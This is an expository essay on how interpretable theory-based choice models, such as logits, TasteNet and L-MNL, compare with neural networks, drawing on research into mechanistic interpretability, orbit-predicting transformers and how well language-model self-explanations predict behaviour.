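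This is correct, but any model that gives every option a positive probability fits the theory in this sense. If we define V_i as the logarithm of P_i, exponentiating it returns P_i, so the model fits the formula even if it predicts that higher fares attract passengers. The theory can rule out such models only when it restricts V, for example by requiring the utility of driving to depend on the time and cost of driving, not those of other options. Logit modellers normally impose that restriction. In the fully connected network that Wang and colleagues describe, every input feeds every utility, so a change in the train fare can alter the "utility" of driving.

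Much of the logit's own specification comes from data. Choice modellers typically write down several competing versions and select one, a process van Cranenburgh and colleagues call time-consuming and often ad hoc and subjective. Theory doesn't determine whether income belongs in the model, or whether cost should enter as dollars or as the logarithm of dollars. The Gumbel distribution isn't a discovery about people either, since early modellers, as Bagheri and colleagues note, simplified the unseen part of utility to keep the mathematics tractable.

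Besides utility theory, van Cranenburgh's team mention regret theory, in which people try to avoid wishing they had chosen differently, and prospect theory, in which they judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. A model derived from any of these theories would meet the second definition, although models derived from different theories can predict different choices.

Bagheri's team built a network that shows how a model's form can come partly from theory and partly from training. It draws random numbers from any distribution the analyst chooses, adds them to the utilities of the options, finds the highest total, and repeats this many times to get probabilities. The utilities can be weighted sums or the output of hidden layers. With weighted sums and independent Gumbel draws, the network matches an ordinary logit model. On travel data from Switzerland and London, it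 did better when the team relaxed those restrictions. In the version with hidden layers, a theory of choice fixes the outer part of the model, and training determines the utilities inside it.

Van Cranenburgh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between theory-driven and data-driven modelling, though they see a fundamental difference in outlook. A theory-driven modeller treats the selected model as a true description of behaviour and draws inferences from it. A machine-learning analyst assumes that the real process is at least partly unknowable, and trusts a model as far as it predicts new data. This seems right as a description of modellers, but to classify models, the second definition needs a threshold for how much of the form must come from theory, and Han and colleagues don't give one.

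### Why the second bus takes drivers off the road

A model can follow from an explicit theory of choice and still give bad answers to what-if questions. In the red-bus case, the bad answers come from one of the three assumptions behind the logit.

Suppose now that the car and the blue bus have the same V, so half of all commuters take each. If red buses that differ only in colour join the route, all three options have the same V and S rises from 2 to 3. The logit then gives each option a third, so the predicted share of drivers falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A sensible forecast would be 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

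The independent draws cause this error. Whatever the analyst has failed to observe about the blue bus, such as hard seats or a commuter's dislike of buses, applies equally to the red one, so both buses should have the same e. The logit draws a new e for the red bus, which gives bus travel a second chance to be chosen over the car.

Modellers can repair this without leaving random-utility theory. A nested logit groups similar options and allows the unseen parts of their utility to be correlated. In this example, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^k), where k is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the buses become more alike. The car gets 1/3 when k is 1 and the buses are unrelated, 41% when k is 0.5, and close to 1/2 as k approaches 0. All of these shares are consistent with people choosing the option they like best. Records from before the red bus arrived cannot be used to estimate k, because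 k has no effect when there is only one bus.

Aboutaleb and colleagues accept that subject knowledge usually gives limited help with the random part of utility. They propose that an algorithm use data to select that part, within limits that keep the model interpretable, while theory continues to guide the rest. So on their view, the part of the model that decides the red-bus forecast should come largely from data.

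### The forecast for San Francisco's new railway

The theory's best-known success is a forecast for a travel option that did not yet exist, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) around San Francisco. While it was being built in the early 1970s, McFadden set out to test his models on this new way of travelling. His team surveyed commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The table shows how the commuters travelled to work.

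| | Actual share | Forecast | Forecast minus actual (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden says this forecast was based very loosely on gravity-model calculations, with some boosterism added. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART's own initial forecast of total ridership for 1975 was also about twice the actual figure, at 258,500 riders compared with 131,400.

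So a theory of how people choose did far better than a formula borrowed from physics. But McFadden writes that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They also predicted too much bus travel, and their error for driving alone, 4.1 percentage points, was much larger than their error for BART.

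The red-bus problem would produce errors in the same direction. If BART resembles a bus more than a car, it should draw its riders disproportionately from the buses. A plain logit draws them from every option in proportion to its share, so it predicts too many people on buses and too few in cars. Overestimating people's willingness to walk would also inflate predicted bus travel, so the four pairs of numbers in the table aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

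It is hard to learn much about reliability from a single forecast, even an accurate one. A better test would use many models, each fitted in one setting and tested in another.

### New people and new lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran such a comparison on choices about risk. Their data came from 44 groups of experimental subjects in 14 published papers. Each observation pairs a two-prize lottery with the guaranteed sum that a subject considered equally good.

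They tested two economic theories. The version of expected utility theory they used has one parameter, which measures caution about risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and allows for people giving too much or too little weight to a probability. They compared these theories with two black boxes: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries.

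When the team fitted and tested the models on the same group, using separate observations for each step, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the advantage was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

They then fitted each model on one group and used it to predict another. To make the groups comparable, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the target group. A score near 1 is therefore about as good as possible. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did equally well on favourable pairs of groups, but the random forest did much worse on unfavourable ones.

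The black boxes' disadvantage seems to come mostly from new lotteries rather than new people. To check whether the flexible models had learned the quirks of particular people, Andrews and colleagues used 30 of the groups, which came from a single study of 30 countries. All but one of these groups had valued the same 27 lotteries, and the last had valued 23 of them. Among these groups, the range of transfer errors was practically the same for every method.

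A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose a model is trained on only one lottery, an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing, which a subject values at 3 dollars. Expected utility theory and a decision tree that always predicts 3 dollars can both fit this observation. For a new lottery that pays 20 dollars with probability 1/10 and 10 dollars otherwise, the theory predicts a value just under 11 dollars, while the tree still predicts 3. The same pattern appears in the full data, but it is weaker. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes. The team estimated that the forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory after training on one of those groups, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other group.

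When a toll is introduced, the same commuters face a new price, so the case is more like a new lottery than a new group of people. This is good evidence that theory can help in exactly the cases a planner cares about, and it counts against Han and colleagues' view that the source of a model's form doesn't affect its usability.

It has limits, though. Neither black box was a neural network. Prospect theory was not purely outside knowledge either, because psychologists developed it to explain how people choose between lotteries, and years of data on such choices had already shaped its formulas. Andrews and colleagues also caution that their main method assumes each new group is a random draw from the same population as the old ones, and they doubt this would hold for the periods before and after a policy change.

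### Predicting orbits without gravity

One hope is that a network might discover the theory by itself if it predicts well enough. Wang and colleagues quote a principle to this effect: "when predictive quality is (consistently) high, some structure must have been found". In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this idea in a field where the correct theory is known.

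Kepler could predict the planets' paths because he knew they were ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa's team simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

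To test whether the network had gone beyond Kepler and learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it a little more to output the gravitational force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m)), where m is one of the two masses, so it did not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

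A search for formulas will return something odd whenever the numbers it receives are bad, so the five strange formulas are probably not five theories inside the network. It is better established that the network's excellent predictions of position did not help it learn about force. The same team found something similar in networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. When they asked one to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still implied the correct set of legal next moves. The network had apparently kept the information it needed for the task it was trained on.

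In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the positions were presented to the network. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it never did well. Liu's team used plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

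They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal values with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only the last two positions, they could read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better predictions.

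Liu and colleagues gave the network the last two positions because, in Newton's theory, the next position depends only on those two if the time steps are short. So the network became Newtonian after people had used outside knowledge to choose part of its form. That makes the result less surprising. Over a short step, the next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force, so a network that predicts well from two positions has little left to learn except the force.

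They speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. It would probably fail if the sun's mass changed, because the sun's pull had the same strength in all their simulations and two positions contain no information about it. If the mass doubled, a physicist would double one number in Newton's formula, but the Newtonian network would go on applying the old force. The Keplerian network would at least have the planet's new motion among its inputs.

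## Why unreadable weights are not the same as no explanation

Liu's team could find the force in one of their orbit networks, and the dimensions of the ellipse in the other, without knowing what any single weight meant. People who call a neural network a black box usually have two complaints. The first is that nobody can say what a given weight does, and the second is that nobody can explain why the model produces the outputs it does. This result shows that the first complaint can hold without the second. A model may deserve both complaints, only the first, only the second, or neither.

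| | Outputs have an explanation | Outputs have no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Readable parts | A logit model derived from utility | A regression on convenient proxies |
| Unreadable parts | A logit model whose time coefficient comes from a network | A network that goes straight from prices and traits to choices |

The logit model in the toll example is readable and has an explanation. Fewer people drive after the toll because commuters weigh dollars against minutes, and the coefficients show how heavily they weigh each.

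A model can be readable without explaining what it predicts. Suppose a city has no records of fares or travel times, but has counted the garages and dogs per household in each district. An analyst uses those two counts to predict how many people drive. Anyone can read the two coefficients, and the predictions may be good. But dogs don't make people drive. They are probably more common in suburbs with few trains, and the formula doesn't reflect that. If the city gave every household a dog, the model would wrongly predict a surge in driving.

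An ordinary network trained on prices, travel times and travellers' traits usually has neither readable parts nor an explanation. It may correctly predict that someone will drive, but we can't say why.

The controversial combination is a model that has unreadable parts and an explanation. Gambhir and colleagues draw up a similar grid for physics and argue that such models generally don't exist. They reason that connecting a model to theory requires identifying some part or behaviour of it, so a model with an explanation must be at least partly readable. That seems right, but the readable part doesn't have to be a weight. Their example is a very long particle physics calculation with nearly impossible integrals. Physicists can still identify how the result scales with the strength of the force, which connects it to theory. Similarly, a network's weights may mean nothing individually and still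 produce a quantity with a clear meaning.

### A network inside a logit model

In TasteNet-MNL, Han and colleagues' hybrid of a neural network and a multinomial logit (MNL) model, that quantity is the time coefficient. The network computes it from a person's traits, and the logit model uses it as if an analyst had estimated it. Training fits both parts together. Prices and travel times never enter the network, so they can affect a choice only through the logit formula.

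To test the model, Han's team invented a population whose tastes they knew. Each person has an income in dollars per minute, and may or may not work full-time and have flexible hours. The true time coefficient is

−0.1 − 0.5 × income − 0.1 × full + 0.05 × flex − 0.2 × income × full + 0.05 × income × flex + 0.1 × full × flex

where full and flex are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The cost coefficient is −1 for everyone, so the time coefficient with its sign reversed is the value of time in dollars per minute. For example, a full-time worker with flexible hours who earns $30 an hour (0.5 dollars a minute) has a time coefficient of −0.375 and would pay $22.50 to save an hour. One of the two travel options also has a constant of −0.1. (The paper's text gives −1.0, but its table of true values has −0.1, and the estimates agree with the table.)

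The team drew 14,000 choices from a logit model with these tastes. They trained on 10,000, used 2,000 to choose among versions of the network, and kept 2,000 for a final test. The best version had one layer of seven hidden units. These are the weights of three of them:

| Hidden unit | Income | Full-time | Flexible | Constant | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4257 | 0.3917 | 0.0479 | −0.0315 | 0.4620 |
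| 3 | −0.0001 | 0.4637 | −0.0764 | 0.4840 | −0.3641 |
| 7 | 0.0396 | −0.5551 | −0.1817 | 0.5089 | 0.4905 |

None of these numbers appears in the true formula. But passing the $30-an-hour worker's traits through all seven units by hand gives a time coefficient of −0.374, or $22.45 an hour, five cents from the true value.

The same arithmetic shows why no single weight has a meaning. If this person did not work full-time, the true coefficient would be −0.275, so full-time work lowers it by 0.1. In the network, this change passes through six units. Units 3 and 7 each lower the coefficient by about 0.17, and the other four together raise it by about 0.24. The total is −0.10, so the network gets the effect of full-time work almost exactly right, although no single weight represents it.

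Han and colleagues compared the network with logit models that leave out two or three of the products of traits in the true formula, and with one that has the correct form. The first four rows of the table give average percentage errors.

| | Misspecified logits | Logit with the correct form | TasteNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Value of time, 200 new people | 9.9% to 13.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
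| Elasticity | 55% to 56% | 3% | 2% |
| Probability of choice | 61% to 62% | 3% | 2% |
| Choices predicted correctly | 72% | 78.5% | 78.6% |

The misspecified logits have a 10% error in the value of time but a 55% error in elasticities, partly because the logit formula exponentiates utilities. The error in the value of time is about $1.70 an hour. A dollar is worth one unit of utility in this population, so when one option takes an hour longer than the other, the difference in utility is wrong by 1.7 units and the predicted odds are wrong by a factor of more than five. Percentage errors also grow large wherever the true probability is close to zero.

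TasteNet is more accurate than the misspecified logits, and it also offers an explanation. If our worker pays $15 more for a trip that is an hour shorter, we can say this is because an hour is worth $22.45 to this person. But the explanation comes from the logit part of the model, which the team wrote by hand and which had exactly the right form because a logit also generated the choices. So the simulation shows that a model with unreadable weights can explain choices correctly, but not that a network would find such an explanation without this help.

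The weights weren't completely unreadable either. Han and colleagues gave the network descriptions of people with different traits and watched which hidden units became active. Units 4 and 5 mostly respond to income and unit 3 to full-time work, while units 1, 2 and 7 respond to combinations of traits. Unit 6 does nothing, since all its weights are zero. Unit 1 is active almost only for full-time workers, and multiplying its weight on income by its weight on the output gives −0.197, very close to the −0.2 in the true formula for income combined with full-time work.

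It is easy to make mistakes when reading weights this way. The paper describes unit 3 as lowering the value of time, but the unit's weight on the output is negative, so the unit makes the time coefficient more negative and raises the value of time. The version of TasteNet for real survey data has 80 hidden units.

The team also fitted the true formula's terms to the network's outputs. The fitted coefficients were −0.483 for income, where the true value is −0.5, and −0.190 for income combined with full-time work. The fit was less accurate for income combined with flexible hours, giving 0.018 instead of 0.05. Fitting these terms is an easier way to learn what the network does than reading its weights, but it relied on knowing which terms to include.

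### Finding the algorithm in a network

TasteNet's designers supplied most of its explanation themselves, but researchers have also found explanations for networks that nobody designed to have one. One example is small transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes the algorithm these transformers learn. Their numbers wrapped around at 113 instead of 12, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

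Their networks represent each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Represent the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

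With k = 1, the number next to the correct answer scores 0.998, so the two are almost tied. The main network in the paper adds the scores from five frequencies, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that comes close at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Nanda's team found regular waves in the weights at only a few frequencies. The last weight matrix had about ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When they replaced parts of the network with the formulas above, it performed just as well and sometimes better.

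*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) explains why such work is necessary. Researchers know the exact value of every weight in a network and can compute its output for any input, yet they do not understand it. The paper uses David Marr's three levels for analysing a machine that processes information: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. Weights belong to the implementation, while the three steps above describe the algorithm, which a person can follow without looking at the weights.

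Zhong and others later found that some networks use a different algorithm, which they named the "pizza" algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). A pizza network averages the two inputs' points on the circle, then doubles the angle of the result. On a 12-hour clock, the average of the points at 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling its angle gives 2, the right answer. But the average of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A pizza network's scores at a given frequency are therefore weak when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, and it has to rely on other frequencies. A clock network doesn't have this weakness. Some networks contain both algorithms, and since both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, their answers alone don't show which algorithm they use.

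The pizza account also had a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong's team had confirmed the doubling step only by listing one layer's output for every possible input. They had explained the network around that layer but left the layer itself as a black box.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a more abstract one, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set, and only 10 is in both sets. In the networks, a unit is active for a set of answers that lie close together at its frequency, and the overlap of many such sets picks out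 the correct answer. McCracken's team found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks differently, as taking a majority vote among frequencies.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Still, researchers have needed several years to explain one of the simplest tasks in the field, even though they already knew the trigonometry that the networks use, and nobody has a comparable textbook algorithm for how commuters choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise, and they think the whole project depends on it.

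Finding an algorithm in a network doesn't guarantee that the algorithm controls the outputs. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports on networks trained on modular addition with many wrong answers in the data. These networks were right only 0.40% of the time, but the angles in their weights still had the correct relationship, and idealised networks built from those angles were right 95.8% of the time.

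### Three things to explain

So it matters which question an explanation is meant to answer. The three-unit toll network predicts that 26.9% of commuters would drive after a 2-dollar toll. A planner who asks why may want to know how the network computes that figure, which it does through a series of sums with a bend at 9 dollars. The planner may instead want to know how the network would respond to a different input, such as a 3-dollar toll, and running it gives 18.2%. If the planner wants to know why commuters resent paying more than 9 dollars, someone has to study commuters.

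Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Carlos Zednik, between what a model does, how it does it, and why, where "why" concerns the model's relation to the world. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, relate a network, a person's interpretation of it, and reality. A network is accurate if it matches reality. An interpretation is faithful if it matches the network and correct if it matches reality, so a model can predict well while every available interpretation of it is wrong.

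Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only produce the same outputs as the model from explanations that also go through the same steps. For example, the clock algorithm would correctly predict a pizza network's answers but wrongly describe how the network computes them.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested their interpretations by intervening on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They calculated how strongly each unit's activity counts for or against a digit, then changed the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against the digit in the image. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from recognising the digit. Getting the network to classify the image as a particular wrong digit was less reliable, working about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

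### Predicting a model's next answer

A planner can find out how a choice network responds to a new toll by running it. Language models accept any text as input, so nobody can try every input. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to inputs they haven't tried. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this called counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a different question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the person should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The share of correct predictions is the explanation's precision.

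On yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. For instance, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't often eat pork, and then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision had almost no correlation with how convincing people found an explanation, so readers can't tell which explanations to trust from how convincing they seem. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but that people can hardly predict anything from them.

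A precision of 80% means little without knowing how often people would have guessed right anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured the improvement:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

In one study, 18 language models judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. One or two facts about each case were then changed, and a panel of five language models predicted the new answers with and without an explanation. The gain is the reduction in wrong predictions, as a share of those made without an explanation. If predictions are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%.

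In 5% to 15% of cases, however, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations made both human participants and language models better at predicting answers to altered questions. The improvement depended on how the researchers altered the question and on who was predicting. It averaged about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already guess more of the answers.

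This dependence on the predictor can distort the test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names scored over 70%. It matched many of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations usually improved the predictions only slightly.

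Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" did not solve the problem, because the best "explanation" then revealed only which name belonged to which label. An explanation can therefore score well in these tests without containing anything about how the classifier works.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking inside a model leads to better predictions of its behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, the names of two inputs caused the model Gemma to misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

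They collected many such cases and asked a strong language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The model could read the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe a network's activations, the values of its units as it processes a text. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The output of the tool that describes activations in free-form sentences included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

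This is fairly strong evidence that learning something about a model's internal state need not help anyone predict its behaviour, but it applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not test methods that trace a computation through the weights, as researchers did for modular addition, and they suggest that such access may be necessary to find causes.

The newest studies reach different conclusions about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne's team found that a model's own explanations led to better predictions than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The team infers that models have some access to their own workings. Karvonen's team trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.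 Both results could be right, because one study compared explanations and the other compared yes-or-no predictions after training.

### What philosophers say about interpretability

Räz thinks the first thing to understand about a model is what it predicts across all possible inputs. He calls this functional interpretability, and it comes in degrees. Ways to achieve it include changing an input to see what happens to the output, plotting the function, and looking at the form of its formula.

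Räz examines two kinds of model that nearly everyone considers interpretable, and finds that people understand them in different ways. In a linear model, a one-unit change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so learning how the model behaves at one point is enough. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and makes one prediction for each, so its prediction in one region can't be inferred from its prediction in another. The only functions that belong to both families are constants. Räz concludes that no single property makes models interpretable, but that one can state clearly what makes each kind interpretable.

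His account also covers models built from bent lines, which are flat up to some point and then slope. ReLU units compute these same functions. He considers such models fairly interpretable when they have few pieces and few interactions, which would include the three-unit toll network.

TasteNet also does well by this standard. In the simulation, its time coefficient depends on income and two yes-or-no traits, so four curves of the value of time against income show everything the network has learned. Han and colleagues plotted these curves, and anyone can understand them without seeing the weights. A dozen traits would require too many curves to do this, and Räz accepts that interpretability declines as the number of inputs grows, but the same is true of linear models.

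According to Räz, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability has no clear meaning, and questioned whether it is an important problem in its own right. A planner might agree, since understanding the model is only a means to setting a good toll.

Räz gives three reasons why functional interpretability matters. These models are mainly meant to predict, so knowing how they behave for different inputs is crucial. Nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does without knowing what it does. And people can't challenge a decision about themselves unless they know what the model predicted. These are good reasons to study a model's predictions, but they don't give a planner a reason to want readable weights.

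Another dispute is about using a model to understand the world, which Räz distinguishes from understanding the model itself. He reports that Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that people already understand machine-learning models well enough to use them this way, and that he and Claus Beisbart challenged her view the same year.

TasteNet gives some support to Sullivan. If it were trained on a good survey, a planner could learn from its curves that full-time workers pay more to save an hour, even if its weights were unreadable. The orbit network of Vafa's team supports the other side, because it predicted positions almost perfectly and the researchers still got five wrong laws of force from it. In the simulation, Han's team could check the curves against tastes they had invented. With real travellers there are no known tastes to check against, and the curves would not show whether full-time workers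 pay more because they have less free time or for some other reason.

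## The third definition: recovering the true values of the interpretable part

The third definition comes from work on a hybrid model that adds a neural network to a hand-written formula. Under this definition, a model is interpretable if it recovers the true tastes that produced travellers' choices. Nobody knows the true tastes of real travellers, but an analyst can invent travellers with known tastes, as Han's team did, and check whether the model recovers those tastes.

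### A formula plus a network

Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018, revised 2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, call this model the Learning Multinomial Logit, or L-MNL. The utility of option i is

V_i = f_i(X; β) + r_i(Q; w)

X contains the variables whose effects the analyst wants to interpret, and f is usually a weighted sum of them with coefficients β. Q contains the other variables, such as the traveller's age or the purpose of the trip, and r is a network with weights w. The logit formula then turns the utilities into probabilities. Training fits β and w together by maximising the likelihood of the observed choices.

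For the commuter in the toll example, f is −3.1 for the car and −2.8 for the train. Suppose the commuter is 60 and has a heavy suitcase, and the network therefore adds 0.5 to the car's utility. This raises the car's utility to −2.6 and the probability of driving from 42.6% to 55.0%. Han and colleagues point out that the network in an L-MNL is essentially a flexible version of the constants in an ordinary logit.

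The December 2018 version of the paper defined interpretability as "the ability of the model to recover the true parameters' values", as Han and colleagues quote it, and applied this only to variables in the hand-written part. By 2020, Sifringer and colleagues had replaced that definition with one requiring that an analyst can quantify the uncertainty of each parameter, and that each parameter has "an understandable or meaningful association" with its variable. They now used the recovery of true values to test models on invented data.

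The new definition is easier to apply, because an analyst can compute a standard error from any survey but can't look up the true coefficients. It is also weaker. A logit model with the wrong form has standard errors and meaningful coefficients, so it satisfies the 2020 definition even when its coefficients are badly wrong, whereas the 2018 definition would exclude it.

### Why the two parts may not share variables

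Suppose an analyst puts the price x in both the formula and the network, and each extra unit of price really lowers utility by 1. Training could find this effect by setting β = −1 and r = 0. It could also set β = −0.4 and r = −0.6x, or β = 3 and r = −4x. All three give the same utility at every price, so they predict the same choices and have the same likelihood. More data would not help to choose between them, because only the total effect of price is identified, not β.

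Training still produces a value for β, but that value depends partly on the random starting weights and on any penalties that keep the network's weights small, neither of which is related to travellers.

Sifringer and colleagues therefore require that changing a variable in the formula has no effect on r. They meet this condition by giving the formula and the network different variables. The network's weights are still not identified, as in any network, but nobody needs to read them.

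*Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) suggests that networks may owe some of their flexibility to this lack of identification. If y = x² and x is spread evenly around zero, the best straight line through the data is flat, so a linear model learns only the average of y. The paper proves that every smooth model whose parameters are identified, in a sense it makes precise, fails in this way on some real relationship. Feed-forward networks don't, since they can always learn at least a weak version of the relationship.

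Some hybrids use the same variables in both the interpretable part and the network. Wong and Farooq (2019) describe ResLogit, which adds a network that corrects each option's utility using the attributes of all the options. They say this design still allows consistent estimates of the coefficients, meaning estimates that approach the true values as the data grow. Even if they are right, the cost coefficient is no longer the whole effect of a dollar on utility, because the dollar also affects utility through the network.

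### The same problem in a linear model

Keeping the price out of the network isn't enough if the network can work it out from other variables. Economists have studied this problem in the partially linear model, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, take from a 1988 paper by Robinson:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

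D = m(X) + V

Here Y is an outcome, D is the variable of interest (say, a fare) and θ is its coefficient. The function g can have any shape and covers the effect of the other variables, X. The function m is the part of the fare that X predicts, V is the part it does not predict, and U is noise in the outcome. Only V carries information about θ. If the fare depends only on distance and X includes distance, V is always zero and g can offset any change in θ, just as r can offset any change in β when price is in both parts of an L-MNL.

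Robinson's approach uses that part directly. It subtracts from D and Y what X predicts for each, then regresses what is left of Y on what is left of D:

θ = average of (D − m(X)) × (Y − E[Y|X]) / average of (D − m(X))²

For example, suppose fares on ten-mile routes average 5 dollars and people make an average of 6 trips a week on them. On one of these routes the fare is 6 dollars and people make 5.5 trips, and on another it is 4 dollars and they make 6.5. Each dollar above the expected fare goes with half a trip fewer than expected, so θ = −0.5.

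In practice, the analyst has to learn g and m from data. Machine-learning methods smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, which makes the learned g slightly biased. Suppose the analyst subtracts this g from Y and regresses the remainder on the fare. If the learned g is too low where fares are high, the regression will attribute that error to the fare. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, this method gave a badly biased estimate of θ, even though the true g was smooth and depended on only a few variables.

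Using the unpredicted part of the fare reduces this bias, because the remaining error depends on the error in g multiplied by the error in m. If both are about 0.1, the product is 0.01, which is roughly the size of the sampling error with 10,000 observations. Chernozhukov and colleagues also learn the functions on one half of the data and estimate θ on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Otherwise, noise that the network has memorised could affect the estimate of θ. They call the whole procedure double machine learning.

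An L-MNL has neither protection. Training fits the formula and the network together on the same choices, and nobody can subtract a prediction from a traveller's utility, because surveys record only the traveller's choice. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus (2024), in *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models*, point out that the model's confidence intervals aren't guaranteed to be the right size. They describe a method by Farrell, Liang and Misra that extends double machine learning to a wider class of models, including logits. In that method, a network supplies the taste coefficients, much as in TasteNet.

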